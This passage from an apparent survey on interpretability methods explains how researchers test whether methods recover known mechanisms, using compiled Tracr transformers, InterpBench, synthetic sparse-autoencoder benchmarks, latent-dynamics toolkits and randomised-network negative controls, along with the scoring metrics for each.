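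These facts describe the simulation, not a rat. The original model did not specify where its cells were, so Głąbska and colleagues spread them evenly through cylinders. For technical reasons, they also switched off the direct electrical connections between axons. A real cortex may well differ on both points, but the simulation's mechanism is still known exactly, so analyses of its data can be checked against it.

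### A chip with one type of transistor, or several

Even the lowest level of ground truth for the 6502, its wiring diagram, is a reconstruction from photographs of the chip, though it is accurate enough to run the games. The higher levels come from computer architecture, which explains how a processor works but not how any particular game does. To check a claim about Donkey Kong's own algorithm, a researcher would also need the game's program.

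One result from this chip shows how a claim can be right at one level and wrong at another. An earlier study took a method for finding cell types in brain wiring diagrams and applied it to a region of the processor. The method sorted the transistors into several "types" by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Jonas and Kording report that one of these types contains the clocked transistors, which hold a digital state. Two others contain transistors with a terminal connected to ground, and these mostly serve as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controls how three registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

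Whether the method failed depends on what "type" means. A neuroscientist who finds several cell types usually expects the cells to differ physically, for instance in their chemistry. By that definition the correct number of types is one, and every distinction the method drew is a false positive. If a type is a role in the circuit, the method did rather well, because holding a state and inverting a signal are different functions. Jonas and Kording call the results "superficially impressive" and say they bring nobody close to understanding the processor. That is fair, though it sets a higher standard than either definition of "type" does. Someone who uses the chip as a test has to choose the definition before running the method, because otherwise the developer can pick the one that fits the output.

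### Compiling a program into a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two ways to make a neural network with a known explanation. Researchers can compile a program into the network's weights, or they can enforce a chosen explanation during training.

Both approaches mostly use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted average over the tokens, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions roughly match these parts.

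Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, then built a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 wherever the token is an x, and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
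3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the program's answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first turns the program into a graph, with the tokens and their positions at one end and the answer at the other. It then lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. Next it translates the operations one by one. The first line becomes an MLP, and the second and third together become an attention head. The compiler assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, and reserves a separate place in the residual stream for every variable. Finally it writes out the weights.

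The finished model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds `is_x`, and one holds `frac_prevs`. Layers have to alternate between attention and MLPs, starting with attention, so the model has four. The second layer writes `is_x`, the third writes the answer, and the first and fourth do nothing.

The third layer calculates the average as follows. An attention head gives every pair of positions a score *s*(*i*, *j*) and converts the scores into weights:

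*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp *s*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ exp *s*(*i*, *k*).

Tracr gives the selected positions equal scores, gives the others lower ones, and multiplies all of them by a large constant, by default 100. After the exponential, the unselected positions have almost no weight, and each of the *i* selected positions has a weight of about 1/*i*. The head's output at position *i* is the number of x's so far divided by *i*. At the letter c, for example, it is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

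Researchers therefore know what each number in the residual stream stands for and which layers do nothing. If a method reports that the first attention layer counts x's, it is wrong, however good its evidence looks. However, RASP can express only some algorithms. It cannot express computations that just make certain tokens more or less likely, as circuits in real language models often do. Compiled weights also look unlike those of trained networks, so a method's success on them may not fully carry over.

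Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled models, and in one case this lost the ground truth, because the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly. They trained a single matrix to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions and left the other weights alone. The letter-counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. They also compressed a model that sorts numbers by working out each number's position and moving it there. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. The compiled model had represented each position with a separate dimension, whereas the compressed one seemed to use a single number.

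Other researchers soon used Tracr models as test cases, but a shortage of programs limited this work. RASP handles all positions in parallel, so even sorting requires an unfamiliar approach. *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write the programs. Its collection contains 121, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which uses RASP programs themselves as interpretations. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering a program from compiled weights.

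Larger algorithms are difficult for the compiler. It gives many variables one dimension for every possible value, and when an operation combines two such variables, it builds a table of all their combinations. For two variables with 100 values each, the table has 10,000 entries. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) cites the size of these representations as a reason for introducing a different compiler, and uses that compiler to build a transformer that solves logic problems.

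### Training a network to follow an algorithm

*InterpBench* took the other approach in 2024, training ordinary transformers to carry out algorithms chosen in advance, most of them Tracr programs. The training swaps internal values between two runs of the network, a technique that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed earlier.

To illustrate a swap in the letter-counting program, let the base input be "x a c x" and the source input be "a x x a". On the source input, `is_x` has the values 0, 1, 1, 0. If the program runs on the base input with these values substituted for `is_x`, it outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Suppose the designers have assigned `is_x` to a particular MLP in the network. If they replace that MLP's output on the base input with its output on the source input, the network should also output 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, and training penalises any difference.

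In symbols, let *H* be the chosen algorithm, *N* the network, *b* the base input and *s* the source input. Write *H*(*b*; *V* from *s*) for the algorithm's output on *b* when variable *V* has its value from *s*, and Π(*V*) for the network components assigned to *V*. The correct output for *b* is *y*(*b*), and *U* is a component outside the intended circuit. Training reduces three terms over many pairs of inputs:

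- Swap loss: Loss[*H*(*b*; *V* from *s*), *N*(*b*; Π(*V*) from *s*)]
- Strictness loss: Loss[*y*(*b*), *N*(*b*; *U* from *s*)]
- Behaviour loss: Loss[*y*(*b*), *N*(*b*)]

The swap loss trains each component to perform its assigned role. The behaviour loss keeps the network's ordinary answers correct. The strictness loss, which *InterpBench* introduced, penalises the network if swapping the values of a component outside the intended circuit changes the answer. *InterpBench* found that without this loss, networks could pass the swap test while outside components still influenced the output. It weighted the swap and behaviour losses at 1 and the strictness loss between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. The 16 main models were each trained until they passed every swap test of both kinds on a separate set of inputs.

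The designers fixed which component does which job, but not how the component does it. They picked each attention head at random from those in the right layer, and training set its weights. One model in the collection follows a hand-written algorithm for completing sentences with the right name. In that model, the designers assigned each step to a whole layer, so the ground truth does not include which head in the layer performs it.

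Whether the intended circuit looks correct also depends on the intervention. In the 16 main models, swapping the values of components outside the circuit between inputs had almost no effect, and neither did replacing their outputs with averages. But setting some of these components' outputs to zero had a large effect. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed the answer on 75 per cent of inputs. The paper concedes that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but adds that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

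A possible explanation is that the strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, because a swap replaces the constant with itself. Zeroing the component removes the constant and can disrupt the rest of the network. Whether such a component belongs to the mechanism is partly a matter of definition, so a benchmark should state which intervention defines its circuits. Training also covers only inputs from the task, so an outside component that is constant on those inputs may vary on others.

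### What later work added

The finished collection contains 86 models, and several groups have since built on it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, relies mainly on scores derived from faithfulness. More exact measures, such as the share of a circuit's true connections that a method finds, require knowing the true circuit, so *MIB* also uses its own model, trained with the *InterpBench* procedure.

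Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added information about function to 84 of the circuits. They traced each component back to the RASP variable it implements and gave it one of five role labels and a short description. In the letter-counting model, an MLP in the first layer is an "indicator" and an attention head in the second layer is an "aggregator". Researchers can now test whether a method explains what a component does, as well as whether it finds the component. However, the mechanisms are small, with 163 components across the 84 circuits, or about two each.

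Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the procedure often fails. They applied it to 30 more programs, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, which left eight usable models. They also examined the 84 program-based models in the original collection. One was defective, and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others under the benchmark's own scoring rules, which leaves at most 35 distinct circuits. Anyone who treats all 84 as independent tests will therefore be too confident in the resulting error rate.

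In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put a known algorithm into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. Their training objective has three terms. One penalises errors on the task, and another penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary text. The third compares the language model's residual stream, after a linear projection, with that of a compiled Tracr model, layer by layer.

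The trained model matched brackets correctly on 99.9 per cent of ordinary test inputs and 98.5 per cent of inputs three times as long. For counting x's, accuracy was 99.2 per cent on ordinary inputs and 2.8 per cent on the longer ones. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model does not seem to represent the program's variables on inputs far from the training data. The planted algorithm is therefore a reliable standard for checking an analysis method only on inputs like those used in training. On other inputs, a method that reports a different mechanism may be right.

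### Planted behaviours and circuits found by hand

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a network more easily than a whole algorithm. Lindner and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which researchers made labels correlate with the backgrounds of pictures, or reassigned the labels. For example, if every training picture of a dog has a bamboo background, and the trained network classifies most pictures containing bamboo as dogs, the researcher knows that the background influences the answer and can check whether a method detects this. But nobody knows which units recognise bamboo or how their signal reaches the output, and the rest of the network remains unexplained. Lindner and colleagues write that such changes give only part of a model a known explanation.

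Hand-analysed circuits come from networks that nobody altered. The best-known one is for indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads, and developers of automatic methods have since checked their methods' results against it.

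This answer key is itself the product of an analysis, and it has gaps. *InterpBench* reports interventions on the components of GPT-2 small using 10,000 such sentences. Some components outside the published circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Interfering with the first MLP changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues had not studied that MLP, so the answer key omits it, and a method that reported it as important would be marked down for a false positive. People also found these circuits largely by ablation and related interventions, so a new method that uses the same interventions may score well by repeating the original analysts' mistakes.

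In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "reference circuits" for both published hand-found circuits and the built-in ones from *InterpBench*. They sensibly test these circuits alongside the alternatives instead of assuming that they are best. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other inputs, the hand-found circuit for indirect objects gave the same answer as the full model 99 per cent of the time. The ten built-in circuits they tested scored between 97 and 100 per cent, so the hand-found circuit does as well as the built-in ones on this measure. However, there is additional evidence for the built-in circuits because they were put there by training, whereas a different circuit in GPT-2 small might match the model's answers as well as the hand-found one does.

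A hand-found circuit can also be a poor test if it is well known. Khan and colleagues were testing language models as analysts, and they left indirect object identification out of their benchmark because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the published circuit. A model could then give the expected answer without discovering anything.

### When only the weights and the task are known

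For most trained networks, there is no description of the mechanism above the level of the weights that is known to be correct. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained on tasks such as copying a sequence or checking brackets. The researchers knew every weight and had an exact definition of each task, but they did not know which algorithm the training had produced.

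They proved that such a transformer is equivalent to a program in a dialect of RASP, with exactly the same outputs, provided that a simple linear operation can replace the transformer's normalisation steps. The program has variables for the many paths that information can take through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with the network's depth. A reader would not learn the algorithm from it, because it restates the network's wiring in another notation. Even an exact program of this kind is ground truth only at the lowest level.

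Huang and colleagues then shortened the programs by removing whatever had little causal effect and substituting simple operations where they could. They accepted a short program if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This often produced a readable algorithm, such as counting open brackets, for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed for networks that did not.

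They suggest that the networks in this second group use more tangled mechanisms. That is plausible, but their method might also have missed a simple program, and researchers have no independent account of these networks to tell them which explanation is right. The short programs they did find also need checking before anyone can use them to validate other methods. A network of this kind can still be a good test system for a more limited claim. If a method infers latent states from a sample of the units, researchers can compare its answer with the full set of activations without knowing the algorithm.

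## How recovery is scored, and why a good fit is not recovery

After researchers decide which facts about a test system count as the ground truth, they score how closely a method's answer agrees with those facts. This recovery score differs from the method's fit, which is how well its answer reproduces the recorded data. Researchers can compute fit on any system, including a brain or a language model, but they can compute recovery only when they know the ground truth. Tests in both fields show that methods with a good fit often fail to find the mechanism.

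### Connections and other lists

Many methods produce a list, such as the pairs of neurons that are connected or the components that belong to a circuit. Each possible item is either real or not, and the method either reports it or doesn't. Let *TP* be the number of real items that the method reports, *FP* the number of false items it reports, *FN* the number of real items it misses, and *TN* the number of false items it correctly leaves out. Then:

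- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)
- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- accuracy = (*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN* + *TN*)

Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of reported items that are real. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

Suppose a test network has 100 possible connections, of which 10 exist. A method reports 12 connections and 8 of them are correct, so it has made 4 false reports and missed 2 real connections. The table compares it with two useless methods.

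| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 12 connections, 8 correctly | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Reports nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Reports all 100 connections | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 10% |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the first method from one that reports no connections, because most possible connections don't exist. The problem gets worse as real connections become rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 possible connections were real, a method that reported none would be 99 per cent accurate.

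Precision is the probability that a reported item is real, so by Bayes' theorem it also falls as real items become rarer. If the first method kept its false positive rate of 4 in 90 in the larger network, it would report 44 false connections along with its 8 real ones, and its precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.15. A developer who publishes only precision or F1 should therefore also say how common real connections were in the test system.

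### Parameters and competing models

Other methods fit a formula with adjustable numbers, or parameters. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for researchers who model people's choices, calls the standard check parameter recovery. The researcher simulates data with known parameter values, fits the model to those data, and compares the fitted values with the true ones. If *t*ᵢ is the true value in simulation *i* and *f*ᵢ is the fitted value, the usual score is their correlation:

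*r* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) / √[Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)² × Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²],

where *t̄* and *f̄* are the averages. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* grades correlations below 0.5 as poor and those above 0.9 as excellent. By that standard, the values of 0.948 and 0.996 in *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, which come from 200 simulated data sets, are excellent.

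A high correlation does not guarantee correct values, since a procedure that doubled every parameter would still produce a correlation of exactly 1. The guide therefore recommends plotting the fitted values against the true ones. Its example is a simulated learner who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out on 20 and 80 per cent of plays. One parameter is the learning rate, and another controls how consistently the learner picks the machine that seems better. The plots showed that the fit recovered the learning rate less well when the consistency parameter was below 1 or above 10. Very consistent learners all behave almost identically, so their choices contain little information about how consistent they are.

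The guide also suggests checking whether the fitted parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones were not. Such a correlation comes from the fitting procedure trading one parameter off against another, but a researcher might mistake it for a fact about people. The guide calls even successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because the researcher fitted the same model that produced the data.

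Researchers can use a confusion matrix to check how well they can identify which of several models produced the data. They simulate data sets from each model and fit all the models to every data set. Each entry in the matrix is the proportion of data sets generated by the row's model that the column's model fits best. With perfect recovery, every entry on the diagonal is 1 and the rest are 0.

*The value of confidence*, a study of learning without feedback, uses this table to report both how often data from model X are best fitted by model Y and how often data best fitted by Y came from X. These can differ a lot. Suppose there are two models, and A fits best on 95 per cent of its own data sets, while B fits best on only 60 per cent of its own. If both models generated equally many data sets, B generated 92 per cent of the data sets it fits best (60 out of 65), but A generated only 70 per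 cent of those it fits best (95 out of 135). A researcher whose real data are best fitted by A should therefore be less confident than the 95 per cent suggests, and the table doesn't help if neither model is right.

### Latent states and features

Latent states are harder to compare because their axes are arbitrary. If someone rotates or stretches the space of latent variables and adjusts the readout, which converts latent states into firing rates, the predicted activity stays the same. A fair score has to ignore such differences. Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, introduced one called State *R*². Let *z* be the true latent state and *ẑ* the state that the fitted model infers. The researcher finds the matrix *A* and constant *b* that bring *Az* + *b* as close as possible to *ẑ*, and then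 computes

State *R*² = 1 − mean‖*ẑ* − (*Az* + *b*)‖² / mean‖*ẑ* − mean(*ẑ*)‖².

State *R*² is the share of the variation in the inferred states that the true states can explain. Suppose the true system has three latent variables, and a fitted model has accurate copies of them plus three unrelated variables that vary just as much. The model's State *R*² is 0.5. If the regression instead predicted the true states from the inferred ones, the score would be 1, because the regression could ignore the extra variables.

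State *R*² has the opposite problem. It is 1 even for a fitted model that contains only one of the three true variables. Researchers therefore report it with Rate *R*², the share of the variation in the neurons' true firing rates that the model's predicted rates explain. A model missing two of the variables would usually have a low Rate *R*².

An SAE's learned features come in no particular order, so researchers have to match them to the true ones before scoring. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let *w*ⱼ be the *L* learned directions and *d*ᵢ the *N* true ones, all of length 1. A matching algorithm pairs them one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the mean matched cosine similarity is

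MCC = (1 / min(*L*, *N*)) × Σ |*w*ⱼ · *d*ᵢ|,

where the sum covers the matched pairs. Pairing one to one prevents a single learned direction from counting as the match for several true features. If the SAE has fewer directions than there are true features, though, the score ignores the features left without a partner.

A simpler alternative is to find the most similar learned direction for each true feature and count the feature as recovered if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. With either method, readers need to know how well random directions would score. For example, with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, the best match for a given feature has a similarity of about 0.35.

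### A toolkit for inferred dynamics

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, October 2026) provides test systems and scores for methods that infer latent dynamics from spikes. Its simplest example is a one-bit memory that receives occasional positive or negative pulses and whose output must match the sign of the latest pulse.

A system with a single latent variable *z* can remember a past input. The variable changes according to d*z*/d*t* = *f*(*z*, *u*), where *u* is the input, and has two stable values with an unstable point between them. Without input, *z* stays at its current stable value, which is how the system remembers. A strong enough input pulse pushes *z* past the unstable point, and it settles at the other stable value. Simulated neurons have firing rates that depend on *z*, and a random process turns these rates into spikes. The method under test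 receives the spikes, and sometimes the inputs, and has to infer *z* and *f*.

The toolkit's five standard data sets come from networks trained on harder tasks, including a three-bit version of the memory task, a collection of 15 cognitive tasks, and reaching with a simulated arm. Versteeg and colleagues use three criteria, each designed to expose a different failure.

| Criterion | Score | Failure | Example in the one-bit memory |
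|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rate *R*² | Underfitting | The model captures the switch from 0 to 1 but not the switch back |
| Simplicity | State *R*² | Feature invention | An extra variable leaves the state somewhere new after the bit returns to 0 |
| Input accuracy | Input *R*² | Dynamical misattribution | The model explains a remembered 1 by an input that never switched off |

Input *R*² is the share of the variation in the true inputs that a linear map of the inferred inputs can explain. Misattribution is easy to miss because the fitted model can have the right latent states and predict the right spikes even though its mechanism is wrong, with the memory in the input instead of the circuit.

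In their first demonstration, Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models to the three-bit memory, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 latent variables. They used neural ODEs, in which a small neural network learns the rule *f*, and gave the models the true inputs. Models with two variables underfitted. As the number of variables increased, State *R*² steadily fell, because the larger models contained activity that the true system did not. The rate at which nearby states drift apart, measured separately, was closest to the true value in models with 8 to 16 variables. By that size, reconstruction had stopped improving and simplicity had begun to decline.

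A second demonstration used a network that stores which of two stimuli it received by shifting the timing of its activity relative to a background oscillation. As the fitted models grew, Rate *R*² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State *R*² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Although this fall was small, the inferred states suggested a different kind of memory, in which the two stimuli produce different average firing rates. Anyone who picked the model with the best reconstruction would have misunderstood how the network stores the stimulus, and could not have detected the mistake from the State *R*², which was still high at 0.92.

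In the third demonstration, the fitted models also had to infer the inputs. Many reconstructed the activity well and had simple latent states but inferred very inaccurate inputs. Versteeg and colleagues compared two models whose latent states both looked almost identical to the true ones. Only the model with accurate inputs had the stable points that store the three bits. A stronger penalty on inferred inputs helped up to a point, but Versteeg and colleagues could choose its strength only because they knew the true inputs. They warn that the same setting probably won't work on other data.

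The simulated arm shows that a test can also be too easy. A linear model, which failed even on the three-bit memory, seemed to capture the latent states of the reaching network. But the model's inputs (the arm's position, the muscle lengths and the target) already contained much of the structure it was supposed to find.

### How invented dynamics can improve the fit

A model with features the true system lacks can reproduce the activity better than a model without them. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, trace this to the readout. A readout is injective if different latent states always produce different firing rates. Many common readouts are not injective, so some of a fitted model's latent variables can change without affecting the rates it predicts at that moment, and training does not penalise these changes.

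The hidden variables can still affect what happens next. A model might have a variable *x* that determines the firing rates and a variable *h* that the readout ignores. Two trials that reach the same value of *x* would have to continue in the same way without *h*, but they can follow different paths if their values of *h* differ. If the model's rule for *x* is too crude to follow the recorded activity, this extra freedom improves the fit, even though nothing in the real circuit corresponds to *h*.

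Versteeg and colleagues found signs of this in their 2023 experiments. They simulated 12 neurons driven by a chaotic system with three latent variables, and fitted models with a linear readout. In models with ten latent variables, about six dimensions had no effect on the predicted rates. Yet models with more than three latent variables reconstructed the activity better than those with the correct number.

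Their remedy was ODIN, a model with an approximately injective readout, which means that nearly every change in the latent state changes the predicted activity. On a harder version of the data, with a nonlinear relation between latent states and rates, ODIN with three variables had a State *R*² of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary nonlinear readout and 0.70 for a linear one. As the number of variables increased beyond three, the ordinary nonlinear readout's score fell rapidly, while ODIN's remained high. This matters in practice because nobody knows the correct number of variables for a brain region.

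Recovery also depends on the part of the model that generates the dynamics. In the 2022 study that introduced State *R*², Sedler and colleagues compared neural ODEs with GRUs, a common type of recurrent network. The GRUs needed ten latent variables to reconstruct a three-variable system as well as a three-variable neural ODE did. The GRUs' State *R*² never exceeded 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the neural ODE. A GRU can represent more complicated dynamics only by adding latent variables, whereas a neural ODE can use a larger network to compute how its existing variables change.

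The toolkit's cycle-consistency score can detect some invented features without the ground truth. It measures how well the inferred latent states can be reconstructed from the predicted firing rates, so variables that don't affect the rates lower the score. It can miss an invented variable that changes the rates slightly. Across the 35 models of the three-bit memory, cycle-consistency closely tracked State *R*².

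Noise in the data can also lead researchers to choose a model with spurious features. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, fitted flexible models of latent dynamics to simulated spikes and compared them with the true dynamics throughout fitting. The models came close to the true dynamics partway through and then gained spurious features, while their predictions for new data hardly changed. Researchers usually guard against overfitting by choosing the model that best predicts held-out data. But those data are noisy too, so the model chosen this way sometimes had the true features and sometimes had spurious ones.

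### Sparse autoencoders with planted features

Interpretability researchers face the same problem with sparse autoencoders, because training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations from a few learned directions and not for finding the directions the network uses. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one leads to the other. They drew 3,200 random directions *f*ᵢ in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each artificial activation as

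*x* = Σ *b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. In one setting all features were equally common, and in the other a few were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models.

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on these data, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct average number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, learned a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

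When the features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. To approximate a list of 100 numbers, it can pick about 20 of 3,200 directions and adjust their strengths, and many different sets allow a decent approximation. Common features also contribute most to the average error, so getting the rare ones right does little to reduce it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it limits every activation to a fixed number of active directions, while the other types have looser constraints. TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features also shows that the data contained enough information to find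 them, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three types failed.

### SynthSAEBench

Real features are unlikely to be independent of one another, as these planted ones were. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also published in February, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Generating an activation involves four steps:

1. The generator decides which features are active. Their probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest, and some features tend to occur together.
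2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is, and two features with the same parent cannot be active together.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which for features lower in a tree also depends on the strength of the parent.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant.

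About 34 features are active in an average activation. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 directions, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer directions than the model has features.

Besides MCC, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate an F1 score for each learned direction by pairing the direction with the most similar true feature and checking whether the two are active on the same inputs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features first and specific ones later, had the best MCC and an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly.

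By contrast, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. They find the direction that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on the remainder. The features overlap slightly because 16,384 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so part of the remainder after each subtraction is a by-product of these overlaps. Adding another direction can therefore reduce the error even if that direction doesn't correspond to any feature that is present.

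Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, which should make reconstruction harder, and it did for the other SAE types. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better as the overlap grew, but their MCC and F1 fell. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen this type and missed the drop in recovery.

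For comparison, linear classifiers trained with the correct answers had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations, although the SAEs had to find it without those answers. The classifiers' accuracy of 0.9998 is not very informative because most features are inactive most of the time.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered under a tenth of the features in one SAE study and performed best in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Korznikov and colleagues counted how many of all the true features an SAE had found. The F1 score in SynthSAEBench is an average over the SAE's own directions, so it leaves out the 12,000 or more features that the SAE has no room for. The true features were also much more crowded in Korznikov and colleagues' study, and SynthSAEBench did not include the TopK type that did best in that study. Neither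 study supports a ranking of SAE types that holds across scores and test systems. How closely SynthSAEBench resembles a real language model is a separate question.

### Negative controls

Unlike these tests, which all check whether a method finds structure that is present, a negative control checks what the method reports when the structure is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 example in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis identified places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests should produce about 50 positive results by chance.

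Interpretability researchers can run a similar control by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with BERT, an early language model, and gave it 300 film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's result is partly genuine, because different words produce different activations even in a random network, and some words are more common in positive reviews. Neither result shows that the network had learned to judge reviews.

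The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network's result with the same analysis of randomised networks, rather than with chance. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller. The number of randomised networks also matters, because a result would beat a single one by luck half the time, but all of 19 only 1 time in 20.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A separate language model then wrote a description of each learned feature, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings,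 particularly among the larger models. When they fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the score fell almost to chance, so it does measure something, apparently a property of the text that is present before the network has learned anything.

A different measure did separate random models from trained ones. Features from random models tended to respond to one specific word or word fragment, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE's description of a random network might be correct, because even random layers preserve some of the structure of their input. It would still be false to claim that the network had learned those features.

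Some methods pass this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw activations without training an SAE. It searched for 175 features in randomised versions of three language models. It found none in two and 11 in the third, Mistral 7B, which is a false positive rate of about 6 per cent for that model. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between words that survive random processing. It used only one random version of each model, so the rates are rough.

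Researchers can also randomise the analysis method and leave the network alone. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but fixed part of each SAE at random values. In one version the learned directions were completely random, and in another they could move only a little from their random starting points. In a third, the part that decides when a feature is active was random. These handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones:

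| Score | Handicapped SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a specific fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the four scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The unfrozen parts of the handicapped SAEs still learned from the data, so the results leave open whether a normal SAE's features are better than random ones. A more demanding test may also separate normal SAEs from handicapped ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SAEs with random directions did markedly worse than normal ones at controlling the circuit for indirect object identification. It also notes that in two of the three model layers tested, both kinds scored only about 0.5 on editing facts, so the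 tie there is not very informative.

The same approach works when the analyst is a language model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude has to work out what a network does from its weights. Some of the networks are untrained, and the instructions for every network offer "untrained / random weights" as a possible answer, in the same words. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it is relying on its expectations rather than the weights.

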